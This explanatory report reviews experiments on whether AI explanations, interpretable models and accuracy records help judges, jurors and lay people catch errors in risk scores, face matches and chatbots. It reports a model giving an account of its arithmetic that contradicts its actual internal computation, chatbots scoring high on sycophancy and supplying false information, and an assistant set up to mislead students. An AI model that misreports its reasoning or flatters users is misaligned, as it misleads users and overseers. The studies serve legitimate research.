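In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) scored 559 online participants' estimates of the risk that each of 30 real defendants would reoffend. Some participants saw only a model's risk score, while others also saw three counterfactuals or a list of the features that had raised and lowered the score. Each kind of explanation improved some aspects of people's judgments, but neither improved accuracy, fairness and reliability together. Wang and Yin (2021) also used a reoffending task in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, and counterfactuals did not seem to improve how well people's trust matched the model's performance.

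The results of one small study are more favorable to counterfactuals. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, had seven therapists and ten lay people assess how well stroke patients moved. Wrong outputs lowered the lay people's scores by 14 points with counterfactuals and 18 points with an explanation that highlighted the important features. The therapists' scores fell by 2.8 and 8.6 points. These figures compare two kinds of explanation, so they don't show that counterfactuals are better than no explanation, and 17 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

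*Features of Explainability* (2022) reports that people trusted counterfactual explanations more, and found them more satisfying, than causal explanations, which give a reason without an alternative. But people were no better at predicting the system's outputs with counterfactuals.

Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask the tool their own "what if" questions. This would at least make it obvious that the changes were hypothetical. But in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), interactive explanations did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with static ones, though people found the AI more useful with interactive explanations in the two tasks about reoffending.

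### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactuals give one value that would have changed the output, such as a defendant's age being 23. An interval counterfactual gives a range of these values, such as any age from 23 to 40, which gives people a better idea of the model's rule.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds with feature importance scores and with no explanation. Their 236 online participants priced Dutch houses with help from an AI model. The counterfactuals described changes to a house that would have lowered the model's estimate by €50,000. Participants first priced 20 houses with the estimate and explanation shown, learning the true price each time. For 20 more houses, they guessed the true price and the model's estimate. Finally, for each of 30 houses, they chose whether to set the price themselves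 or leave it to the AI. More accurate prices gave them a better chance of winning a £50 gift card.

People who had seen interval counterfactuals let the AI set the price significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. Single-value counterfactuals and feature importance scores made no significant difference. When some of a house's details were hidden, every group relied heavily on the AI, and the advantage of intervals disappeared.

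This greater reliance probably improved their scores, since people tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves. But the experiment can't show that the reliance was calibrated. Participants apparently chose before they saw the AI's price for the house, so they were deciding how much to trust the model in general and couldn't reject a price that looked wrong. Röber and colleagues also kept the model's accuracy the same throughout, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted. Participants might have trusted a worse model just as much if its intervals were equally clear.

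It is also unclear whether people relied more on the model because they understood it better. Those who had seen intervals were no better than the others at guessing the model's estimates for new houses. They priced the first 20 houses more accurately than people without explanations, but the single-value group's advantage fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.079), and the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment gives some reason to prefer intervals, but it doesn't establish that they succeed where single values don't.

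### Contesting an output and judging whether it is right

Counterfactuals are most useful to an adjudicator when someone disputes a fact they change. Suppose the 21-year-old's lawyer produces a court order dismissing the pending charge. The judge can confirm the dismissal, and the counterfactual shows that the tool would not have rated him "high" risk without the charge. The change is no longer hypothetical, so the judges' objection to counterfactuals doesn't apply.

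Counterfactuals can also help people spot a faulty system. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants had to tell a flawed game-playing AI from a normal one. With computer-generated counterfactuals, 90% succeeded, significantly more than without them. Counterfactuals taken from recorded games worked less well, partly because people found them confusing.

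Counterfactuals can detect discrimination more easily than they can rule it out. If changing only a person's race changes the output, the output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In the law school example, Wachter and colleagues found that the counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, while those for white students changed only their test scores, so a white student's explanation would not have revealed the bias. They recommend statistical analysis of many decisions to find such bias.

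Whether a small change would alter an output doesn't settle whether the output is right. Hale's match depends on the detective having brightened the frame, which may have recovered real detail or distorted the robber's face until it resembled Hale's. The counterfactual would be the same in either case. To find out which is more likely, somebody would have to brighten frames of known people and count how often the system then ranks the right person first.

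## Does it help to show the model's internal workings?

In experiments so far, showing lay people a model's internal workings has done little to help them catch its mistakes. People who could see the complete formula of a very simple model were often worse at correcting its large errors. When people saw displays of the activity inside a language model, their ratings moved closer to the display, but that doesn't mean they could tell right outputs from wrong ones. The internals are more useful to experts, who can use them to work out where a model is likely to fail.

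Some models are easier to explain mechanistically than others. The hypothetical pretrial tool's list of points is a complete account of how it works, but nobody can follow every step of a face-matching network.

### A formula that anyone can read

Showing a model's workings is easiest when the model fits on one screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 lay people estimated the prices of New York flats. Most had help from a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature of a flat by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's estimates. Everyone saw the same flats and, with one exception,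 the same estimates, so differences in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten flats, learning the true price each time, and then priced twelve more. The last two were oddly laid out one-bedroom flats, a real one with two bathrooms and an invented one with three. The model overpriced both because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were.

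People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's estimates, so they understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed those estimates no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following them more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than they were. On the three-bathroom flat, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated estimate than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom flat, seeing the weights made people's prices less accurate but didn't significantly change how far they departed from the estimate.

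| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of visible weights on correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they heard about the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about odd layouts | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

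The harm was modest. In the three experiments that found an effect, the published test statistics imply that people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the wrong estimate than people who could not, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the harm. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's estimate before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula guessed accurately, so they had a figure in mind that was far too high when they chose a price. Those who couldn't see it guessed lower, seemingly because they assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout. But the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also suggest that the numbers distracted people from the flat itself. This is supported by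 the fact that the difference disappeared once a message warned people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual.

Seeing the model's weights therefore didn't change how people used good estimates, and it sometimes made them more likely to follow a bad one, so their sensitivity fell slightly. This evidence comes from one kind of model and a few unusual flats, and participants earned a fixed fee regardless of performance. Jurors have more reason to take care, and Hale's lawyer can warn them about what is unusual in the camera frame.

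The visible weights were much more useful to the researchers than to lay people, whom they distracted. The researchers needed flats that the model would price badly, and they found them by noticing how much it added for each bathroom. They write that this would have been harder with a black box, a model whose workings people can't see or can't follow.

### The case for readable models in court

Some researchers would keep black boxes out of court. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build models that people can understand instead of adding explanations to black boxes, which is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable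 model is similarly accurate. That rule would probably allow black boxes for very few such decisions.

Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, apply the idea to criminal cases. They want the government to justify any system that lawyers, judges and jurors can't fully understand. Courts have often tolerated black boxes on the assumption that they are more accurate, an assumption Garrett and Rudin call a myth. They cite research that used two features to match the accuracy of COMPAS, the program that scored Eric Loomis, which uses up to 137 features of a person's history and circumstances.

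They also argue that criminal records contain many errors, which lawyers can't trace through a model they can't read. Officials can also use a model wrongly. Broward County in Florida apparently spent years assessing people awaiting trial with a COMPAS score designed for parole. A defence lawyer who could see the formula would have had a better chance of noticing. Readable models are also easier to check for discrimination, because anyone can see whether race is an input without having to infer it from the outputs. And an expert can answer questions in cross-examination about the factors behind a score only if she knows them.

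Some programs are black boxes only because their workings are secret, as those of New York City's DNA program were. A court can order disclosure, but that won't make a large neural network understandable.

Whether a readable alternative exists depends on the field. According to *From understanding to justifying*, most forensic fields have no statistical model that is both explainable and able to produce likelihood ratios. In biometrics, which includes face matching, deep neural networks produce these ratios very well. Rudin may be more optimistic, since her abstract lists computer vision among the areas where interpretable models could replace black boxes. On present evidence, her rule would be much easier to apply to risk scores than to the match against Hale. Prosecutors could reasonably reply that nobody has offered them an equally accurate face-matching system that is readable.

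The price experiments also suggest that jurors might not catch the mistakes of a model they can understand. Participants understood the two-feature formula well enough to predict its estimates but still went along with its worst mistake. A right to a readable model would help a defendant mainly by letting the defense lawyer and an expert search it for faults, which they would then have to explain to the jury.

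### Scores for each part of the input

If a model is too complicated to show whole, an analyst can instead use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it influences the output. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes one family of these scores, Quantitative Input Influence, which can rate combinations of facts as well as single ones. Calculating the scores is not straightforward, because influence can be defined in several ways.

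The pretrial tool shows why. It labelled the 21-year-old defendant "high" risk because of three facts. Here are four correct ways to divide the credit among them:

| What the analyst calculates | Missed date | Pending charge | Under 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, compared with an older defendant with a clean record | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Points, compared with an older defendant who has one missed date | 0 | 1 | 1 |
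| Effect on the label of removing one fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect on the label over every order of adding the facts | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, the missed court date gets no credit because the defendant used for comparison also missed one. An analyst could defend that comparison if most defendants in the county have missed a court date. In the third row, each fact gets full credit for the label because the model would not assign the label without it, so the credits add up to three labels instead of one.

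The last row uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among players who cooperate. The analyst starts with none of the three facts, adds them one at a time in each of the six possible orders, and records which addition changes the label. The label always changes when the last fact is added, and each fact is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a value of one third. These values always add up to the total change, which is one reason analysts like them. But a judge who saw three equal bars could conclude that the missed date counted no more than the defendant's age, though it added twice as many points.

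A judge therefore can't interpret a bar chart of attributions without knowing what the analyst compared the defendant with and whether the bars divide up the score or the label. Whoever supplies the chart makes those choices. Such attributions also reveal little about the model's computation. If two models gave the same output for every possible input, a method that works by changing the inputs would produce the same attributions for both, however differently they worked inside.

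### Coloured words and eyewitnesses

Attributions did little to help lay people in the experiments on puzzles and house prices already described. Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, used a task closer to a juror's, in which people judged witnesses who had picked a suspect from a lineup. People tend to think that a confident witness who says "I remember his eyes" is less likely to be right than one who says "I remember him". The researchers tested whether an AI system could remove this bias.

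Their 1,010 participants read witnesses' statements and rated how likely each identification was to be correct. One group had no AI help, a second saw the system's estimate of that likelihood, and a third saw the estimate with a graphical explanation that coloured particular words in the statement. The last group also saw coloured words, in a design intended to make people think before accepting the estimate.

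The bias disappeared among participants who found the AI system very useful and persisted among those who distrusted it. People resisted the system's advice more when a witness mentioned a feature, as in "his eyes", in all three groups with AI help, including the one that saw the plain estimate. The researchers had expected the coloured words to increase this resistance by drawing attention to such phrases. Palo Alto University's summary of the study rates the plain estimate as more effective than either design with coloured words.

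Participants who found the system useful may have differed from the others in other ways, since they weren't assigned to that group. The experiment also couldn't measure sensitivity, because the identifications it used were confident and correct. Anything that made people more willing to believe a witness who mentioned a feature would have looked like an improvement.

A follow-up did include wrong identifications. Kelso (2024), in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, found that AI help made people better at telling correct identifications from incorrect ones when the witness mentioned a feature or claimed to recognise the suspect, but not when the witness said only that he seemed familiar. Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues (2025) published the same conclusion in *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness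 identifications*. This is encouraging for AI help in general, but an accurate estimate alone could produce the whole improvement, so the finding doesn't show that an explanation adds anything.

### Reading a trait from a network's activity

A full mechanistic account of a neural network has to start from its activations. In a language model, these are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every word or piece of a word in the text. Researchers treat each list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. They have found that many traits, such as empathy or toxicity, correspond to directions in that space. The further the activations extend in the "empathy" direction, the more empathetic the reply is likely to be.

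Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this into a display for lay people. They built the first version in *Neural Transparency* (2025) and improved it in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026). To find the direction for empathy, they instructed Llama, a small open model, to answer a set of questions with empathy and then to answer the same questions coldly. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted the cold average from the empathetic one. The result is an arrow, **v**, that runs from cold to empathetic.

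The 2026 study then scored the activations at the end of each user message, **a**, just before the model began its reply:

> *s* = (**a** · **v**) / |**v**|²

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom is the squared length of **v**. For example, in two dimensions, if **v** = (3, 4) and **a** = (6, 3), then **a** · **v** is 3 × 6 + 4 × 3 = 30, |**v**|² is 3² + 4² = 25, and *s* is 30/25 = 1.2. The activations extend 1.2 times the length of **v** in the empathetic direction. A negative score would mean they pointed towards coldness.

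The 2025 study divided by |**v**| instead, which gives 30/5 = 6. The 6 is a distance, while the 1.2 is a multiple of the gap between the cold and empathetic averages. Multiples are easier to compare across traits because the gap may be much wider for some traits than others. Both studies rescaled the scores before showing them to anyone.

The score leaves out everything that doesn't lie along **v**. In the example, the part of **a** in the empathetic direction is 1.2 × (3, 4) = (3.6, 4.8), and the remainder is (2.4, −1.8). Activations with the same first part but a different remainder would also score 1.2. Each list of activations in the 2026 study's model contains 4,096 numbers, and the study's display showed six traits, so users didn't see most of the information in the activations.

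### Tracing how an answer came about

A trait score describes a model's state at one moment, whereas circuit tracing attempts to follow the steps from a question to an answer. Researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Many of this network's units respond to a single recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given question, the researchers then graph which units activated which others on the way to the answer. They can test the graph by changing the corresponding activity in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

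Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed activity for Dallas leading to activity for Texas, which led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

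The same work shows that a mechanistic account can contradict a model's written rationale. The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one that estimated the sum and one that found its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they tried. Even for those questions, the graphs left some of the model's computation unexplained, including what determined which earlier words the model drew on at each step. The figure comes from 2025 methods applied to a model now several generations old, so current methods may explain considerably more.

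A success rate of a quarter would be a serious limitation in court. Researchers can choose questions that their method handles well, but the parties to a case need an explanation of the output they are arguing about. If the rate were the same for disputed outputs, an expert could not satisfactorily explain three out of four of them. Someone would also have to interpret the explanation for the court. Karny and colleagues (2026) describe the available circuit-tracing tool as one for technical users, and they built their own display because such tools require specialist knowledge.

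### What lay people did with the displays

In the 2025 study, 80 people each wrote instructions for a chatbot meant to give emotional support, then predicted how strongly it would show various traits. About half then saw the trait scores on a circular chart, where a longer wedge meant a stronger trait, and everyone chatted with their chatbot for up to ten minutes.

People's predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They mostly overestimated good traits, such as honesty and empathy, and underestimated sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree. Still, their predictions rose and fell with the scores for every trait. One participant who had explicitly asked for truth and honesty saw on the chart that the chatbot gave both little priority, and then received false information from it.

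Despite cases like that, the chart didn't change what people built. Those who saw it wrote about as many versions of their instructions as those who didn't (1.64 and 1.58 on average), and the finished chatbots had similar traits. The people who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, but they liked it, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7.

They also trusted their chatbots more afterwards, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 for the group without the chart. Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart raised trust, but the evidence is weak. Trust didn't rise significantly more in one group than in the other, so part of the gap may have been there from the start. The gap was also the only significant result among ten comparisons of survey answers. If the chart did raise trust, that would be worrying, because the chatbots were no better.

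The 2026 study used a more demanding design with 246 people. Everyone first chatted with a bot without any display. In a second session, one group had no display, another saw a chart of the bot's trait scores at the start of the conversation, and the third saw a chart that changed after every message, with a panel showing each trait's history. Participants rated the bot on six traits before and after chatting, and the researchers measured how far those ratings were from the trait scores.

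Without a display, people's ratings were far from the scores, and chatting with the bot made the ratings slightly worse. After the chat, the groups that saw a display gave ratings 0.36 standard deviations closer to the average score, and the changing chart did better than the fixed one by 0.32. People without a display became more confident that they could predict the bot's behaviour (up 0.41 points on a seven-point scale), although their ratings were no more accurate. People with a display did not become more confident. The rise in confidence was only just significant, so the evidence that displays limit overconfidence is weaker than the evidence on ratings.

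### Reading the gauge

The main objection to the 2026 result is that the researchers marked people's answers against the display itself. People who saw the display would therefore score better than people who didn't, whether or not it showed the model's workings accurately. The results fit this objection. The largest improvement, 0.49 standard deviations, was in the ratings people gave before the chat, when the scores they had to match were on the screen.

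Karny and colleagues reply that participants couldn't just copy one reading, because they had to judge the bot's behaviour over a whole conversation. That is true, but participants could still take their answer from the display by averaging several readings, and the panel with each trait's history made this easier.

Their validation of the scores is a better answer. Another language model, Claude, wrote instructions that called for each trait at ten levels, from lowest to highest. The requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores for each of the six traits (*R*² ≥ 0.90). In the 2025 study, *R*² had ranged from 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, to 0.90. Three people also rated a sample of the instructions, and their ratings were within about one point of the requested level on average. In simulated conversations, messages intended to bring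 out a trait moved its score in the right direction, though the sycophancy score barely rose.

The scores therefore measure something about how the model is set to behave. But this validation compares them with the instructions the model received, not with readers' judgments of its replies, which can differ from the scores. One participant asked a bot for advice on making friends, ignored the chart and gave the bot the highest possible empathy rating because its replies were "very kind and empathetic". The bot's empathy score was negative after every message, and the study counts this case among its larger errors.

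Karny and colleagues could be right about that participant. They chose activations because a model may be inclined to flatter a user in ways that a reader can't see in its wording. But kind replies are also evidence of a kind bot, and the score could be wrong. To find out whether it is, researchers would need a separate measure of behaviour, such as whether the bot later gave false answers to please the user.

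Neither study tested whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Participants rated a chatbot's character and never had to accept or reject an answer. A better test for courts would give half of a group of mock jurors a mechanistic account of each face match, then compare how well the two halves tell correct matches from false ones.

### The spectacles in Hale's case

A juror who heard that most of Hale's score came from units that respond to heavy glasses frames would probably doubt the match, and she might be right to. But she would have to trust the researcher's claim that those units respond to glasses rather than dark eyebrows, for example. She would also need to know how much of the score the researcher had failed to trace.

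The researcher could support her account by suppressing those units and running the search again. If Hale fell from first place to fortieth, the match depended on them. The defence could make much the same point by editing the spectacles out of the frame and searching again, and the jurors could follow that test without knowing what a unit is. The mechanistic account would still have been useful, because without it the defence might not have thought to test the spectacles.

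## Does the model's record of past accuracy help?

A model's track record is more direct evidence of whether an output is right than any explanation of how the model produced it. But an adjudicator can apply that record to a particular case only if testers ran enough tests on similar cases and measured the right kind of error. In most experiments, accuracy figures changed how much lay people followed a system in general but did not help them spot its mistakes.

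### How much a clean record proves

A face-matching system that makes no mistakes in a vendor's test of 300 photographs could still have a true error rate above zero. A system that errs once in a thousand tests, on average, would get through 300 without a mistake about three times in four.

If the error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, a statistician sets that chance at 5% and solves for *p*:

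> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in 3/*n* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 error-free tests, 3/*n* is 1%. A system that was wrong 1% of the time or more would have less than a 5% chance of such a record, so the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Thirty error-free tests support only a claim that the rate is below 10%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% requires 3,000. One mistake in 300 tests raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

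The rule assumes that each test adds new information. If the 300 photographs show only ten people, or all come from one camera on one night, they count as far fewer than 300 tests.

The system that picked out Martin Hale ranked the right person first in 80 of 100 night-time frames. With so few tests, its true success rate on such frames could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%.

### One match among a million comparisons

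Vendors often give the rate at which a system wrongly matches two different people. That rate applies to a single comparison, but a search makes a great many.

Suppose a system makes one false match per 10,000 comparisons. If the police already suspect a man for other reasons and compare only his photograph with the camera frame, a match is strong evidence against him. But if they search a database of a million faces that includes the robber's, they should expect about 100 false matches as well as the true one. Without other evidence, each person matched has about a 1% chance of being the robber.

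| Faces searched | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 2,000,000 | 200 | 0.5% |

The last column assumes that the robber is in the database and that the system always matches him. A prosecutor could truthfully tell the jury that the system makes a false match only once in 10,000 comparisons, and the jury could easily conclude that the defendant was almost certainly guilty.

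Better systems produce fewer false matches but don't eliminate them. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) gives an example false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition, compared with 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. If the face recognition rate applies to each comparison, a search of two million photographs would still produce about two false matches.

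The system in Hale's case returned a ranked list, and its testers measured its 80% success rate by searching for people whose photographs were in the database. If the robber has no driving licence, and so is not in the database, the system will still rank somebody first. If only half of all robbers are in the database, the top name will be right about 40% of the time. The search also selects people who look like the robber, so jurors who compare Hale's photograph with the frame will probably see a resemblance whether or not he is guilty.

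### Do the tests resemble the case?

The best face recognition systems reach 99.95% accuracy in standard evaluations. In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue that such figures are weak evidence of accuracy in police work. The main US evaluation relies mostly on mugshots. Webcam images from service desks make up about 14% of the total, and these are less controlled than mugshots but still very different from footage of a rainy street. The evaluation's searches cover up to 12 million faces, while some systems in use search hundreds of millions, and accuracy tends to fall as the database grows. A British evaluation that London's police cite included few people aged 12 to 18 and no children under 12.

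Canmetin and colleagues contrast these scores with an independent review of live face recognition trials in London, which could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. The contrast is striking but a little unfair, because an unconfirmed match isn't necessarily wrong and the two figures measure different things. Cameras in a crowd mostly scan people the police aren't looking for, so even an accurate system can produce more false alerts than true ones.

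Known failures can't replace a test either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. These cases show that errors can put innocent people in jail, but we can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody has counted how many arrests followed a search or how many mistakes went undiscovered.

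Risk scores are harder to test than face matches, because testers often can't establish the right answer. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on these tools in criminal courts. Most studies count someone as reoffending if the police rearrest them or a court convicts them, so the results depend partly on how heavily the police patrol an area. Researchers also can't observe what people in jail would have done if a judge had released them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more faith in studies of whether defendants came back to court, because that is easier to measure.

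Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that labels everybody low risk will be right more than 95% of the time without helping the judge tell defendants apart. Researchers therefore prefer the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. One review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. But the AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. A judge who reads a score as "a 10% risk" needs to know whether 10% of the people with that score reoffend, and very few studies report this.

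Draft Rule 707 would let validation studies make up for the lack of an explanation, so a poor match between those studies and the case could do a lot of damage.

### What an average hides

Suppose the testers sort the 100 night-time frames by whether the person wore heavy spectacles, as the robber did. The system was right on 72 of the 80 frames without spectacles and 8 of the 20 with them. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but the rate that applies to Hale's match is 40%.

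Breaking a record down into groups leaves fewer tests in each, so the accuracy estimates are less certain. With 8 right out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Testers can't split the frames by spectacles, camera, age and lighting at once without running out of frames. The mechanistic account of the match helps because it gives them a reason to start with the spectacles.

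An average can also hide how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know". Two language models might each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one gives 18 wrong answers and responds "I don't know" 12 times, while the other gives one wrong answer and responds "I don't know" 29 times. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but when they give an answer, the first is right about 80% of the time and the second about 99%. A tribunal member reading an answer needs to know how often the model is right when it gives one, which the overall accuracy doesn't show.

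### Hearing about accuracy and experiencing it

A single accuracy figure doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so a juror can at most use it to follow more accurate systems more often than less accurate ones. Several experiments have tested whether people do this.

The classic study is *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). In its first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to see each other again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Everyone saw the same predictions, but different groups heard that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or heard nothing. People who heard 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often.

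Halfway through, everybody learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far. The claimed accuracy then mattered much less, accounting for 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched, down from about 6%. In a later experiment, people followed the model more when the halfway report showed it doing better, but they also still followed it more when the claimed accuracy was 90% than when it was 50%. People therefore used both the claim and the model's record, and seeing the record partly corrected the effect of the claim.

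People may also trust a model more simply because they are given an accuracy figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trying to detect deception trusted a model more after hearing that it was 50% accurate than after hearing no figure. Restating the accuracy as a frequency removed almost all of this effect.

Yin and colleagues showed people the model's score on a screen, which rarely happens outside an experiment. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can work out a system's record for themselves. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability. Some then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an older language model. For each of these students, it argued for the right answer in either all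 of the first four conversations or none of them. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about.

When students learned the right answer after each conversation, 67% of those with the reliable assistant gave in to it the fifth time, compared with 21% of those with the unreliable one. When they didn't learn the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Without the answers, students who had been misled four times in a row apparently didn't notice, or didn't notice enough to act differently.

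A good record makes people follow a system's rare mistakes along with its correct answers. Those students had good reason to trust an assistant that had been right four times out of four, and 67% of them gave up a correct answer on its advice. Relying on a system with a strong record is often still worthwhile, but it leaves more work for whoever is supposed to catch the mistakes.

But feedback doesn't always help. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that defendants would be rearrested or miss court, and 732 people to estimate the chance that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases, most with help from a tool's risk score. The researchers scored each estimate from 0 to 1, based on how close it was to the actual outcome. In the pretrial task, people averaged 0.750 alone and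 0.774 with the tool, while the tool by itself scored 0.803.

People who learned the outcome after every case did no better than people without the tool, at 0.751. The outcomes were all yes or no, and many people began to predict 0% or 100% after seeing the first one. The best design had people make their own estimate before seeing the tool's, which raised the average to 0.782.

People's opinions of the tool's accuracy did not rise with its performance on the cases they had seen. They also didn't generally rely on it more when its predictions were better. Of ten comparisons, one showed the desired pattern and three showed the reverse. Reliance varied with the defendant's race. When the tool gave a higher risk than people would have given unaided, it moved the standard group's estimates about half the way towards its own for black defendants, but only 12% of the way for white defendants.

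Green and Chen treat the failure to adjust as a failure of judgment, which is only partly fair. If a tool gives a defendant a 30% risk and he is rearrested, it scores badly on that case, but 30% may have been the best possible estimate, and nobody could have known in advance to ignore it. The participants also all used the same tool, so differences in how well it performed for each of them were largely luck. The students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues had an easier job, because their assistant had been either always right or always wrong. Evidence in court is usually more like the risk score, with scattered errors that are hard to recognise even afterwards.

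*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with 418 people in the UK, which followed a plan registered in advance. Participants rated a model's assessments of 15 skin images for signs of melanoma. Beforehand, some saw examples of confident or unconfident outputs. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the output.

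That disclosure was the only factor that reliably affected how close people's ratings of individual cases came to the model's real performance, but the effect appeared in only about half of the analyses. The examples made little difference, whether they were flattering or not. People's ratings also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since nobody told them which outputs were right.

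Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience mattered more than the introduction, because the set of images people saw explained far more of the variation in calibration. This is weak evidence, because the model was more accurate on some sets than on others. People who gave every set the same rating would have been close to the truth on some and far from it on others without learning anything. The study also measured how people rated the model, not how much they relied on it. Still, it gives some support to telling jurors about a specific weakness, and the weakness it disclosed is very close to the one in Hale's case, where the detective brightened the frame.

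### What jurors do with error rates

Information about error rates can correct overconfidence in a forensic method. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020), 897 mock jurors read about a shop robbery in which the only link to the defendant was a fingerprint or a voice recording. Information about error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two-thirds for the fingerprint but had no such effect for the voice comparison, which jurors already doubted. When the fingerprint expert gave a likelihood ratio instead of declaring a match, an instruction about error rates no longer reduced guilty verdicts.

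The figure's effect therefore depends on what jurors believe before they hear it. Learning that face recognition fails in one night-time frame out of five could make a large difference to Hale's jurors if they think it is nearly infallible, but might change nothing if they already distrust it.

The format matters as well. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, gave 738 people a murder case that included fingerprint evidence. Some read a likelihood ratio, and others read counts of how examiners had performed in tests. For example, examiners correctly called 99 of 100 pairs of prints from the same finger a match, and wrongly called one of 100 pairs from different people a match. The judgments of those who read the counts followed the strength of the evidence more closely.

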